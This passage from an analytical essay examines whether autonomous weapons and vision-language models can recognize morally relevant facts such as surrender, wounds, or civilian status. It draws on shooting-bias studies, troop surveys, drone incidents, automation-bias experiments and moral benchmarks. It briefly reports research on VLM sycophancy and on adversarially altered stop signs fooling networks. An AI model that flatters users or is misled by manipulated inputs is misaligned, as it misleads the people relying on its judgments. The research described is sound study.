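Later research suggests that racial bias in decisions to shoot is real but small. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin (2015), in *Is the evidence from racial bias shooting task studies a smoking gun?*, combined 42 studies and found average differences of about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Training also seems to help. When Correll and colleagues compared more than 200 police officers with members of the public in 2007, both groups' reaction times were biased, but the officers were more accurate and, unlike the public, didn't need less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white man. Lois James and colleagues (2016) found the opposite bias in *The Reverse Racism Effect*. The 80 officers they tested with life-size filmed scenes were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. The officers may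 have been thinking about the consequences of shooting a Black man, or about the researchers watching them.

*The turban effect* (Unkelbach, Forgas and Denson, 2008) is probably the closest of these experiments to recent wars. In it, Australian students were more likely to shoot figures in Muslim headgear. But the participants in these experiments were not in danger, and the games leave out much of what the soldier facing the wounded fighter has to judge. Each figure is either armed or unarmed, and none tries to surrender.

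Renic and Schwarz cite a 2018 study by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from people misidentifying their targets. This figure is not an error rate, because it leaves out the occasions when soldiers correctly held their fire. It suggests that a machine could save many lives just by classifying people more accurately, but it doesn't show that any machine can do so.

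### What troops in Iraq told the Army

A soldier may mistake a civilian for a fighter, or may know that someone is a civilian and not care. A US Army survey is more informative about the second problem. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006) presents a survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, conducted between August and October 2006. Earlier surveys in the series had covered mental health, and commanders in Iraq asked for this one to cover ethics as well.

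The Sun Journal reported that only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops were also reluctant to report each other. *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (Morgan, 2007) reports that 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent Iraqi. Dawn reported that about half of the soldiers and two-thirds of the marines would not report a member of their team for lesser offences, such as mistreating a civilian or needlessly destroying property.

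Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reports that about one in ten troops surveyed admitted to mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging Iraqi property, when it wasn't necessary. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had angry thoughts about non-combatants did not act on them. That is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which some troops said they had mistreated non-combatants.

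These answers are disturbing, but not all of them show a failure of perception. A marine might know very well that his friend has murdered someone and keep quiet out of loyalty or fear. A marine who says he kicked a civilian "when not necessary" recognizes, at least in hindsight, that the kick was unnecessary, and he may have seen at the time that the man was harmless. The question about dignity and respect comes closer to measuring discernment, since someone who doesn't think civilians are owed respect is less likely to notice when they need it. But a soldier could disagree with that statement and still refuse to shoot an unarmed man.

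The percentages are also a poor guide to the US Army as a whole, because officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat, according to HuffPost. They are a better guide to the soldiers who had to decide whether to shoot. However, people tend to under-report their own misconduct, so the true rate of mistreatment in these units may have been higher than one in ten.

### Seeing from a distance

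Graves was seven hundred yards from the German in the bath and saw him through a telescopic sight. A soldier can therefore recognise a fellow human being from far away if he can see enough detail. Drone crews may watch a person for days before an attack, and Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in a note that many accounts of this work describe its intimacy and psychological strain.

But the crew also has to interpret the picture. In February 2010, a US drone crew in Nevada followed a group of vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for several hours. David Cloud reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of an Afghan war tragedy* (Los Angeles Times, 2011), drawing on a transcript of the crew's conversations. Analysts watching the same video in Florida reported that there might be children in the group. The crew was sceptical and complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles.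 When the travellers stopped to pray, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. US helicopters then attacked. The travellers were civilians, and local elders said that 23 of them died.

Prayer seems the kind of peaceful activity that made Walzer's soldiers lower their rifles. This crew had watched for much longer than Orwell did, but they expected to see fighters, and the prayer fitted that expectation. The analysts in Florida had the same video and came closer to the truth, so a poor picture can't fully explain the crew's mistake. One case doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, and soldiers on the ground make similar ones.

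Under many proposals for controlling autonomous weapons, a machine would classify the target and a person would only have to approve the attack. A different risk here is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. Two recent studies have tested this bias in security decisions.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then an unmarked image that they had to identify from memory as one or the other. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Before the task, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a strike causes, and had warned them that the robot could be wrong. Its opinions were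 random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer about 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 per cent in the second (423 people). Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final ones were little better than chance.

The problem was that participants couldn't tell the robot's advice was useless. Changing their minds after hearing advice wasn't a mistake in itself, since good advice would have made them more accurate. They were students and online volunteers who had never used the system. A trained operator who saw the outcome of each strike might learn to distrust the robot, though in a real war the outcome is often hard to establish.

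Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the study can't show how trained soldiers would behave. But a short introductory course might do more harm than good if it taught operators just enough to trust the system too much.

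Evidence from a real war is harder to check. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that intelligence officers in Gaza had sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. His sources were anonymous. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved every attack but sometimes checked little more than the target's sex, which hardly distinguishes a fighter from a civilian.

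### Cold killing and hot killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz argue that such habits are part of a much older pattern. They point out that some of the worst atrocities have been cold and systematic, though they concede that atrocities often come from rage or hatred. Their main psychological source is Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence. In authorisation, someone in authority orders or tolerates the killing, so the killers no longer feel the decision is theirs. Routinisation divides the work into small tasks and leaves few occasions to ask what it is for. Dehumanisation deprives the victims of their standing as people. Kelman thought it also damages the killers, who stop acting on their own values.

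Renic and Schwarz's examples include the Vietnam War and the American drone programme. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which rewarded units for killing as many suspects as possible, and soldiers came to treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. According to an intelligence source, drone programme analysts called a target a "selector" and stopped using his name, so they had dehumanised him before anyone asked whether killing him was legitimate. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to make all this worse, because operators will defer to a machine they don't understand, and the work of killing will be spread among programmers and officers who never face a particular victim.

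This is a plausible account of how discernment fails, and the automation experiments support part of it. But the people in the historical examples were fully capable of moral perception, and Renic and Schwarz accept that systems run by people fall short "constantly". Like Skerker and colleagues, they object that autonomous weapons lack even the capacity to do better. That objection leaves open whether the weapons would kill more innocent people than human soldiers do, and the history of earlier systems can't settle the question.

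Arkin, whom they quote, draws nearly the opposite lesson from soldiers' failures, arguing that robots can do without emotions that cloud judgment. Some evidence suggests that anger, at least, does harm. Jolie Baumann and David DeSteno's *Emotion guided threat detection* (2010) found that making people angry caused them to mistake more harmless objects for guns, though making them sad or happy did not. In the Iraq survey, Harben reports, soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen a lot of combat and of those who screened positive for a mental-health problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that misconduct increased with stress.

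The survey can't show that anger caused the mistreatment, because angry soldiers may also have seen more fighting or served under worse sergeants. But suppose that it did, that half the troops were angry, and that the angry half were exactly twice as likely to mistreat someone. With an overall rate of 10 per cent, the rates for the two halves would be about 13 and 7 per cent. Calming everyone down would then reduce the overall rate to about 7 per cent, leaving about two-thirds of the mistreatment. The survey covers acts such as kicking, which an autonomous weapon wouldn't commit, and provides little evidence about how often soldiers fire at the wrong person, which a comparison with a weapon would need.

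Critics such as Heller are right that machines should be compared with real soldiers, but real soldiers differ enormously. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers who had recently lost comrades to mines and booby traps killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Anger probably played a part, and so did orders. The soldiers could see that they were shooting women, children and old men, so mistaken identity does not explain the killings. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air, landed between the soldiers and a group of surviving villagers, and got the villagers out. A weapon ordered to kill everyone in the village would have felt no anger, but it would have stopped only if its designers had foreseen such an order and programmed the weapon not to carry it out.

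## What can a weapon's sensors and software recognise?

To refuse such an order, a weapon would first have to recognise the villagers as people it must not attack. The soldiers at My Lai could see this, but a machine has to infer it from sensor readings, and its designers have to decide in advance which readings will count as a target.

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a paper from a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, contrasts two ways of directing force. Someone who fires a rifle or an artillery shell chooses where and when the force arrives, because she believes the target is there. Someone who lays a mine or launches an autonomous weapon chooses a type of thing to attack, and the sensors determine where and when the force arrives. The target profile is the set of sensor readings that represents that type of thing. For a common kind of anti-personnel mine, the profile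 is a weight of more than ten kilograms on a pressure plate. Other weapons use the shape of a heat source, the sound of a ship or the way an object reflects radar. The weapon attacks if the readings match the profile and its other conditions are met.

A mine that detonates under anything heavier than ten kilograms uses weight as a proxy for enemy soldiers, but cows and most children also weigh that much. Article 36 describes every profile as an approximation of what its designers intended. A narrow profile, such as the sound of one particular warship, will rarely match anything else but may miss the ship if a repair changes its engine noise. A crude profile misses fewer of its intended targets but also matches more of the wrong things. The longer a weapon operates, and the more varied its surroundings, the more likely it is to encounter something its designers didn't think of.

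Simple profiles can fail even against aircraft. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery had a human crew, but a British inquiry found that the system had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile, partly because the system's criteria for such missiles were too broad.

According to PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), operators of older systems could probably understand what would trigger the weapon, since its target profiles were fixed and simple and the operators were close enough to switch it off. Newer weapons move around more and recognise targets in more complex ways. If a network has learned its target profile from examples, a commander may have no list of features to read. Article 36 adds that such a network may mistake an object for a target even when a person would see no resemblance,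 so the commander can't predict its errors by imagining lookalikes.

### What a signature leaves out

Sensors can measure a signature, which is a physical pattern such as heat, shape, sound or movement, but being a civilian or hors de combat is a status that depends on people's actions, intentions and circumstances. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that civilians are protected from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Anyone who is unconscious or shipwrecked counts as hors de combat. Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not protected.

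Suppose two men carry identical crates down the same road. One is taking ammunition to a machine-gun crew, and the other is taking tinned food to his mother. Their sensor signatures are the same, although only the first man is taking part in hostilities. A sharper camera would show the crates in more detail but not where they are going. If the designers use "man with crate near the front" as a proxy for "person taking part in hostilities", they discard the morally important fact before the weapon has sensed anything.

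A soldier, like a machine, senses signatures and has to infer a person's status from them. Her eyes receive only light, and she infers that a man is a civilian from his appearance and from what she knows about the road, the war and people in general. People can also use crude proxies. Article 36 notes that US officials reportedly assumed that military-age men killed in drone strikes were combatants. The important questions are therefore how much inference a case requires and whether software can make it.

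Article 36 separately objects that a weapon with a profile for people attacks them as sources of certain data, which the paper considers dehumanising for soldiers and civilians alike. This objection is close to Sparrow's argument about respect and has similar strengths and weaknesses. It would apply even if the weapon's inference were perfect, and it doesn't bear on how often the weapon would be wrong.

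### From a red cross to a judgment of proportionality

A marked hospital is the easiest case for a machine. Its sensors can detect the large standard emblem, or it can identify the building from its own position and a list of protected sites. This takes little inference as long as the emblem is visible and the list is up to date. However, smoke may hide the emblem, and an unmarked hospital is still protected. A hospital can also lose its protection if fighters use it to attack the enemy, though normally only after a warning. Software that always spared marked hospitals would miss this exception, but its error would be to hold fire.

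To recognise a person carrying a rifle, a weapon's sensors must detect a human being and a long object, and its software must infer that the object is a rifle. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a machine might identify enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat source close to something that reflects radar as a firearm does. This could work where everyone with a gun is an enemy soldier. Elsewhere, the person may be a police officer, a shepherd guarding his flock or a medic, who may carry a light weapon for self-defence without losing legal protection from attack. To distinguish these people from enemy fighters, the software would have to infer what they are doing with the gun and on whose behalf. The method would also miss a fighter who had left his rifle indoors.

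In a 2012 chapter on military robots, Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello distinguished battlefields without civilians from places where civilians live. A robot only has to find people if everyone present is a fighter, but when civilians may be present, someone has to tell them from fighters, which often means attributing intentions. Psychologists call this ability mindreading, and it includes guessing what people believe and fear as well as what they want. For example, a woman running towards a checkpoint and shouting may be attacking it, or she may be chasing a child who has run ahead. Her speed and direction are the same in both cases, and a soldier decides between them partly by asking what would make a person run like that.

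Human Rights Watch (2012) went too far when it claimed that fully autonomous weapons "inherently lack" the human qualities they would need to comply with the law, including the ability to understand people's intentions. As Sparrow says, if humans can recognise surrender, a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in theory do it too. A weapon also doesn't always need to know what someone intends. It may have to work out why a woman is running towards it, but a man walking away with empty hands is no threat at that moment, whatever he is thinking. Humans also misread other people, as the drone crew in Nevada did when they took prayer as a sign that the travellers were Taliban.

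For the wounded fighter, the sensors have to register that the rifle has left his hand, that one arm has risen partway, and perhaps that he is bleeding. The order of events matters, so a single image may not be enough. The software then has to infer whether he intends to surrender and, separately, whether his wounds have left him unable to defend himself. If they have, he is hors de combat even if he hasn't signalled anything. Neither surrender nor incapacity is certain here, since a man who can half raise a hand may be able to throw a grenade. Software that recognises only the standard gesture of surrender will miss fighters who are protected only because of their wounds.

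Proportionality is even harder to recognise. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe an armed drone that finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, an apartment building to its north and a taxi parked to its south. The drone's sensors can detect the vehicles and buildings. Software could estimate how far the blast would reach and, from the time of day, how many people are probably inside. But the value of destroying the convoy depends on what it is carrying, where it is going and what both commanders plan to do next, and none of this is visible from the air. Even if the drone had all these facts, no sensor reading would correspond to "excessive".

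These four cases are ordered by how much someone has to infer, which doesn't always match how hard they are for a machine. A muddy red cross at night might be harder to recognise than a soldier standing in the open with both hands up.

### Why surrender is hard to recognise

In his 2015 paper, Sparrow assumes that machines will be good at telling soldiers from civilians in some settings, but argues that they may still shoot people who have surrendered. Part of his argument is that a machine that can visually identify a soldier must also recognise what he is doing, such as dropping a weapon or leaving cover. At the time, even the best systems could not reliably recognise objects from a moving vehicle in natural light. This part of his argument is now dated, because software can describe much of what people in a picture are doing.

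Sparrow's other argument depends less on the state of the technology. The signals for surrender vary between countries and between kinds of military unit, and the two sides may not share the same conventions. Recognising surrender therefore means recognising intentions, and he distinguishes three. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and give himself up to the enemy, intend the enemy to recognise this, and intend his signal to be so clear that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third is needed because surrender is a performative act, like making a promise. If a soldier means to stop fighting, giving the signal makes him someone the enemy may not attack.

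The wounded fighter's half-raised hand shows why the third intention is a problem. He may intend to give a signal that nobody could reasonably miss but be physically unable to do so. Whether missing his signal is negligent depends on what a careful observer would make of it, which a sensor can't measure. The law also depends on such a judgement, since it protects a person who is recognised as hors de combat or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such.

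Fake surrender makes the problem worse. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, which is a war crime when it leads to killing or injury. In some circumstances, soldiers may fire at people who appear to be surrendering if it is reasonable to conclude that they are faking. A weapon that held its fire at every sign of surrender would be easy to exploit, because fighters could raise their hands whenever it approached and pick up their rifles after it left. Sparrow grants that a machine could probably recognise a fake surrender if the fighters opened fire at once. It would be harder to decide what to do if the same unit raised its hands again, because to attack, the machine would have to be extremely confident that the first surrender was fake and that the fighters had the same intention now.

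Sparrow adds that even an honest surrender to a flying weapon is complicated, because the weapon can't take prisoners. If no troops are nearby to take custody of a man who surrenders to it, he would be within his rights to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Both sides know this, so they may come to suspect every surrender to a machine, which Sparrow thinks would be disastrous. Engineers would find this hard to fix, because even a weapon that recognised the man's intention perfectly could have nobody to hand him over to.

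Sparrow also considers ways to avoid the problem. If a person had to approve every attack, the weapon would no longer be autonomous and would be useless where the enemy jams communications. If it attacked only people who were firing, it could hardly kill anyone who had surrendered, but enemy troops would learn to stop shooting when it came near. Sparrow thinks the weapon would then lose much of its military value, although he accepts that one that stopped enemy fire just by circling overhead would be worth having. This design seems excellent for the wounded man, who would be safe as soon as he dropped his rifle. Another suggestion is that every unit should carry an electronic surrender beacon. That would replace an ambiguous gesture with a signal any receiver could pick up, but it would not help a man who was separated from his unit or too badly hurt to reach the beacon.

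Sparrow offers three possible standards for how reliable a machine must be. It might have to do as well as soldiers actually do, as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. He thinks people who justify the rules of war by their consequences should accept the lowest standard, because a machine that met it would do no more harm than the soldiers it replaced. Those who think a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked should require at least the standard of reasonable effort. The argument for near-perfection is that a machine's performance has no obvious upper limit, so human limits don't excuse its mistakes. Sparrow doesn't choose between the three. Near-perfection is the hardest to defend, since an army that waited for it might keep using soldiers who shoot more surrendering men than a less than perfect machine would.

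This matters less for weapons that strike soon after launch. Sparrow thinks it may be plausible to make the person who launches such a weapon responsible for checking whether the enemy has surrendered. Someone who launches a weapon that circles for hours before it finds a target can't make that check.

### Two ways to build in restraint

Ronald Arkin, who holds that robots need only do better than the average soldier, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in the 2000s, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor checks each attack proposed by the rest of the robot's software before the robot can carry it out. It turns the information it has into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" and compares them with two sets of rules. The attack must break no prohibition from the laws of war, and the mission's orders must require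 it. If either condition fails, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. Otherwise, it looks for the way of attacking that is expected to do least harm to bystanders, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the importance of the target.

This structure is sensible because it makes not firing the default and records why the robot did not fire. But the governor works only on descriptions that other parts of the system supply, and Arkin acknowledged that he was assuming accurate target recognition would become possible. His procedure for enemies who have surrendered or been wounded is to call friendly troops to take them prisoner, but this step applies only after something else has established that a man has surrendered. Whether the governor would spare the wounded fighter therefore depends on whether it receives the label "surrendered".

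The proportionality check has a similar gap. A computer can pick the least harmful of several attacks if someone supplies estimates of the harm. To decide whether even that attack is too harmful, it needs a figure for how much civilian harm is acceptable for each kind of target. A person has to choose that figure before the mission, without knowing about the taxi or the hospital. McDowell would recognise the problem, since choosing the figure takes the judgment that the rules were supposed to replace.

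In more recent work funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Arkin and colleagues are developing scores for how ready a weapon is to act legally and ethically in a given kind of mission. A zero means the proposed use would be illegal, a one means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean improvements on that minimum. Added letters show that the use goes beyond what the law requires, for instance by accepting a disadvantage to reduce civilian harm. Part of the score comes from simulating many variants of a mission, which should expose bad decisions cheaply and before anyone gets hurt. Simulation is weaker evidence about what a weapon can recognise, because it contains only the kinds of confusion that someone thought to include.

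In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) consider Arkin's governor the most advanced attempt at "maximally-just" AI. They think it tries to do too much, because software that reasons about everything ethically permissible has more opportunities to introduce fatal errors. They propose "minimally-just" AI instead. People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon's software can only call off the attack. It does so if it unexpectedly finds a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender. For example, a missile on its way to a building might detect a red cross on the roof and abort.

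This proposal is attractive because its mistakes are mostly less dangerous. If the software misses the red cross, the missile does what it would have done without the software. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, the missile avoids a lawful target, which could lead to deaths on the attacker's own side but doesn't kill a protected person. The software could make things worse if officers trusted it and checked targets less carefully, like the volunteers who deferred to a robot's random advice in the drone-strike experiments.

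An enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy, and that the Red Cross could help to identify false markings. The software would also respond only to protected signs that the people choosing the target hadn't expected, so they could still attack a building they knew to be falsely marked. An enemy might also alter a sign so that a machine misreads it but people notice nothing. One research team made a network read altered stop signs as speed limit signs. Another team found that software which first has to locate the sign in a wider scene wasn't fooled. Galliott and Scholz want the code and training images to be public so that others can find and fix such weaknesses, though this would also help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

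Article 36 raises a deeper objection to software that looks for protected things. The law presumes that people are civilians unless there is evidence that they aren't. A weapon that holds back only when it detects a sign of protection reverses that presumption and leaves civilians to identify themselves. The objection is powerful against a weapon that chooses its own targets and treats the absence of a red cross as permission to attack, but much weaker against Galliott and Scholz's proposal, in which a person should already have established that the target is lawful.

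The two authors acknowledge, though, that their constraints vary in difficulty. Emblems and map coordinates are close to what sensors measure, but signs of surrender raise all the difficulties Sparrow describes. A first version might protect the hospital but do little for the wounded man unless he had a beacon.

### Twenty fighters in a crowd of a thousand

Even accurate software can be wrong about most of the people it identifies as fighters. Suppose 1,000 people are in view and 20 of them are fighters. The software correctly classifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians. It will flag 19 of the 20 fighters, but also 49 of the 980 civilians (5 per cent). Of the 68 people it flags, only 19, or about 28 per cent, are fighters.

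The software is 95 per cent accurate, but that figure includes hundreds of civilians it correctly classified as civilians. A program that labelled everyone in this crowd a civilian would be 98 per cent accurate without identifying a single fighter.

The share of flagged people who are fighters depends heavily on the mix of people present. If 500 of the 1,000 were fighters, the same software would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so 95 per cent of those it flagged would be fighters. A test with equal numbers of fighters and civilians would therefore be a poor guide to how the weapon would perform in a town. Article 36 makes the same point about a weapon that homes in on engine heat, whose chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

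Raising the 95 per cent would help little unless the software misjudged fewer civilians. If it caught all 20 fighters but still misjudged 5 per cent of civilians, 29 per cent of the people it flagged would be fighters, which is hardly better than before. If it instead misjudged only 1 per cent of civilians, it would flag about 10 of them, and the share of fighters would rise to 66 per cent. Designers can also make the software require stronger evidence before it flags anyone. It might then flag 10 fighters and 5 civilians, so that two-thirds of those flagged were fighters, but it would miss 10 fighters who might go on to kill someone. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, which is a good reason to accept some of that risk.

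A second check can help a great deal. If another program with the same accuracy made its mistakes independently, and both had to agree, they would flag about 18 fighters and 2 or 3 civilians. But mistakes are rarely independent. If the first program mistook a farmer's spade for a rifle, the second may do the same. In the worst case, all 49 civilians would be flagged again. They may be mostly farmers, or mostly men in a certain kind of dress, and an average doesn't show which. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to treating reliability as a simple measure that anyone can easily derive. In this example, a commander would need to know not only the accuracy percentage but also who is likely to be misidentified and whether the two programs tend to make the same mistakes.

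The calculation also counts every fighter as a lawful target. If 2 of the 19 fighters had surrendered, the software would still have classed them correctly as fighters, but only 17 of the 68 people it flagged could lawfully be attacked.

The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is right about 95 per cent of each group. But she usually looks harder at some people than others, such as those at a window a shot came from, who are much more likely to be fighters than the people in the bread queue. Software could benefit from using context in the same way. A system that only told a patrol where to look could be useful even if just 28 per cent of the people it flagged were fighters, but a weapon that fired at everyone it flagged would kill more than two civilians for every fighter.

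### What is known from the field

Measuring how often a weapon misclassifies people in a real war would require knowing about everyone it sensed, including those it rightly left alone, and what each of them was doing. Some of the best-known public figures instead measure how often attacks succeed. In 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The rate rose mainly because drones could reach their targets when jamming would otherwise have cut them off from their pilots. The increase doesn't show how well the software tells one kind of target from another, let alone a fighter from a civilian.

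Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Pentagon's Maven system, which advises people, identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Soldiers in a US Army corps could do so 84 per cent of the time. These figures are old for this technology, and later versions may do much better. The drop in snow suggests that weather can matter as much as the quality of the software. Recognising a tank is also much easier than recognising whether a man is surrendering.

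Yuval Abraham's sources also said that officers had checked a sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that about 90 per cent were connected with Hamas. The Israeli military disputes the sources' account of the system. If the 90 per cent figure is right, it is the share of marked people who were correctly marked, so it corresponds to the 28 per cent in the calculation, not the 95. It does not measure how many militants the system missed. A connection with Hamas also does not show that someone was a fighter, let alone that he could lawfully be attacked when a bomb arrived.

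It can be unclear from the public record whether an autonomous attack even took place. In 2021, a UN panel reported that drones or autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating forces in Libya in 2020. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone. Galliott and Scholz note that many AI failures go unreported for commercial reasons or because they are classified. Armies also have a motive for secrecy, since an enemy who knew what a weapon fails to recognise would know how to hide from it.

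Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, responds to the objection that autonomous weapons can't pick up the subtle cues that distinguish civilians and people trying to surrender. He acknowledges that modern autonomous weapons have "very real limitations" but considers them an impressive technical achievement and a step towards less brutal warfare. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) emphasises that users can't determine in advance who or what these weapons will strike, because the weapons rely on generalised profiles. Both could be right, since a weapon might hit fewer civilians than artillery does even if its user can't predict which ones. To convince outsiders that its weapon hits fewer civilians, an army would have to publish separate error rates for fighters, civilians and people hors de combat, and the conditions in which it measured them.

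## Can AI models pick out what matters morally in a scene?

Developers usually train weapon software for a narrow job, such as finding vehicles. A vision-language model instead learns from a huge variety of text and images, so it can describe a picture and answer questions about it. Given a photograph of the wounded fighter, such a model might report that he seems to be giving up, even if nobody had given it a rule about surrender. The more help the model got in reaching that answer, the weaker a sign of discernment it would be.

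To test whether a model notices what matters, researchers could show it the photograph, ask what the patrol should do next, and check whether the answer mentions the hand. If they instead told it that a wounded man has dropped his rifle and half raised a hand, and asked whether it would be wrong to shoot him, they would test only its judgment, because the description has already picked out the facts that matter. To test how it acts, they could let it control a simulated weapon and see whether it fires. A system could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. John, in Blum's subway example, would probably pass a test of judging and fail a test of noticing.

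### Moral questions about pictures

Most well-known tests measure moral judgment. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) such as ETHICS and Moral Stories present every case in words. A description such as "he pushed her down the stairs" already picks out what matters morally, so the model doesn't have to notice it.

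More recent benchmarks use images. *MM-MoralBench* (2024) has 4,640 synthetic pairs of images and text, and sets models three tasks: judging whether the behaviour in an image is morally wrong, identifying the kind of moral concern it violates, and choosing between two responses to the situation. Another benchmark, Moralise, has 2,528 real-world images. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses both to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with its user. To prevent models from relying on captions, the researchers kept only the 1,264 Moralise images that had none, and 600 MM-MoralBench images that made sense on their own. Half of those 600 show something morally wrong, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time.

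The researchers tested thirteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models from the Qwen, LLaVA and InternVL families. The newest came out in 2025. There seem to be no published results on these images for their successors, so a weakness found in the thirteen may be absent from newer models.

Without a caption, a model has to find the wrong in the picture, but this still doesn't quite test whether it would notice the wrong unprompted. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026), which also uses Moralise, prompts the model to "evaluate the morality of the behavior depicted in the input", so the model doesn't have to discover that the scene raises a moral question. Joan had no such prompt on the subway. The pictures probably help too, because people illustrating cruelty tend to put it in the middle of the frame. A camera at the end of the street might record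 the fighter's hand as a few dozen pixels between a parked car and a shop sign.

The most informative scores come from *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and Jin, 2026), a benchmark that pairs 8,444 images with 21,977 descriptions of actions. People rated how morally acceptable each action was in its setting on a five-point scale. The benchmark also records whether they based their judgment on the text, the image or both. This is useful because people can judge some actions without the picture. Beating a child is wrong in any setting, but whether someone may throw stones into the sea depends on whether the picture shows swimmers.

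The models scored well on NDCG, a measure of how closely their ranking of actions matched the human one. But when the researchers compared two actions for the same image, the models agreed with people about which was more acceptable only 53 to 62 per cent of the time, even though the average human ratings differed by at least a full point. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

NDCG can hide this kind of failure because it can give a short list a high score even when the order is wrong. In one common version, a model that ranks an action rated 3 above an action rated 4 scores about 0.94 out of 1, although it got the only comparison wrong. Nobody should expect a model to match the average ratings on every pair, because individual people also disagree with the average. The fairest human baseline would be how often one person orders such pairs the same way as the rest of the group. That rate is probably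 well above 62 per cent when the averages are a whole point apart, but it has to be measured.

Comparing actions within one scene is close to what the soldier has to do. She can shoot, order the man to crawl into the open, or wait. A model could reliably tell cruel pictures from kind ones and still not help her choose.

A discerning observer also changes her judgment when something relevant changes, and keeps it when only irrelevant things do. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* tests whether models keep their judgments when the input changes but the moral situation doesn't. A changed verdict is a sign of instability, and the paper's subtitle calls the models' morality "fragile". *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* adds that existing image benchmarks lack systematic control over visual details, which makes it hard to tell what a verdict depends on. For the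 wounded fighter, researchers would need pairs of pictures that differ only in the position of his hand, and other pairs that differ only in the colour of his boots. If a model uses the right feature, its verdict should change with the hand but not with the boots. Overall accuracy can't show this, because a network that had learned to spare people near white cloth might also score highly.

### The feature problem

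Benchmarks also reveal little about noticing for a more general reason. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a system has to work out which aspects of a situation are morally relevant before it can apply any norm. They call this "the feature problem" and argue that current approaches have no general method for it. The designers of a benchmark decide beforehand which features matter, write them into the cases, and score the answers accordingly. The results can't show whether a system would find a relevant feature that the designers hadn't thought of. Designers would be unlikely to think of the shoelaces of Tsu's forgetful boyfriend, for example.

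The paper, which appeared in August 2026, audits nine benchmarks for moral reasoning. Three get partial credit for testing moral salience, and none gets full credit. The paper also discusses how Joseph Kwon and colleagues tried to generate the features automatically by prompting a model to extract the salient information from several variations of a scenario. Its authors think this works in controlled settings but doesn't generalise to new situations.

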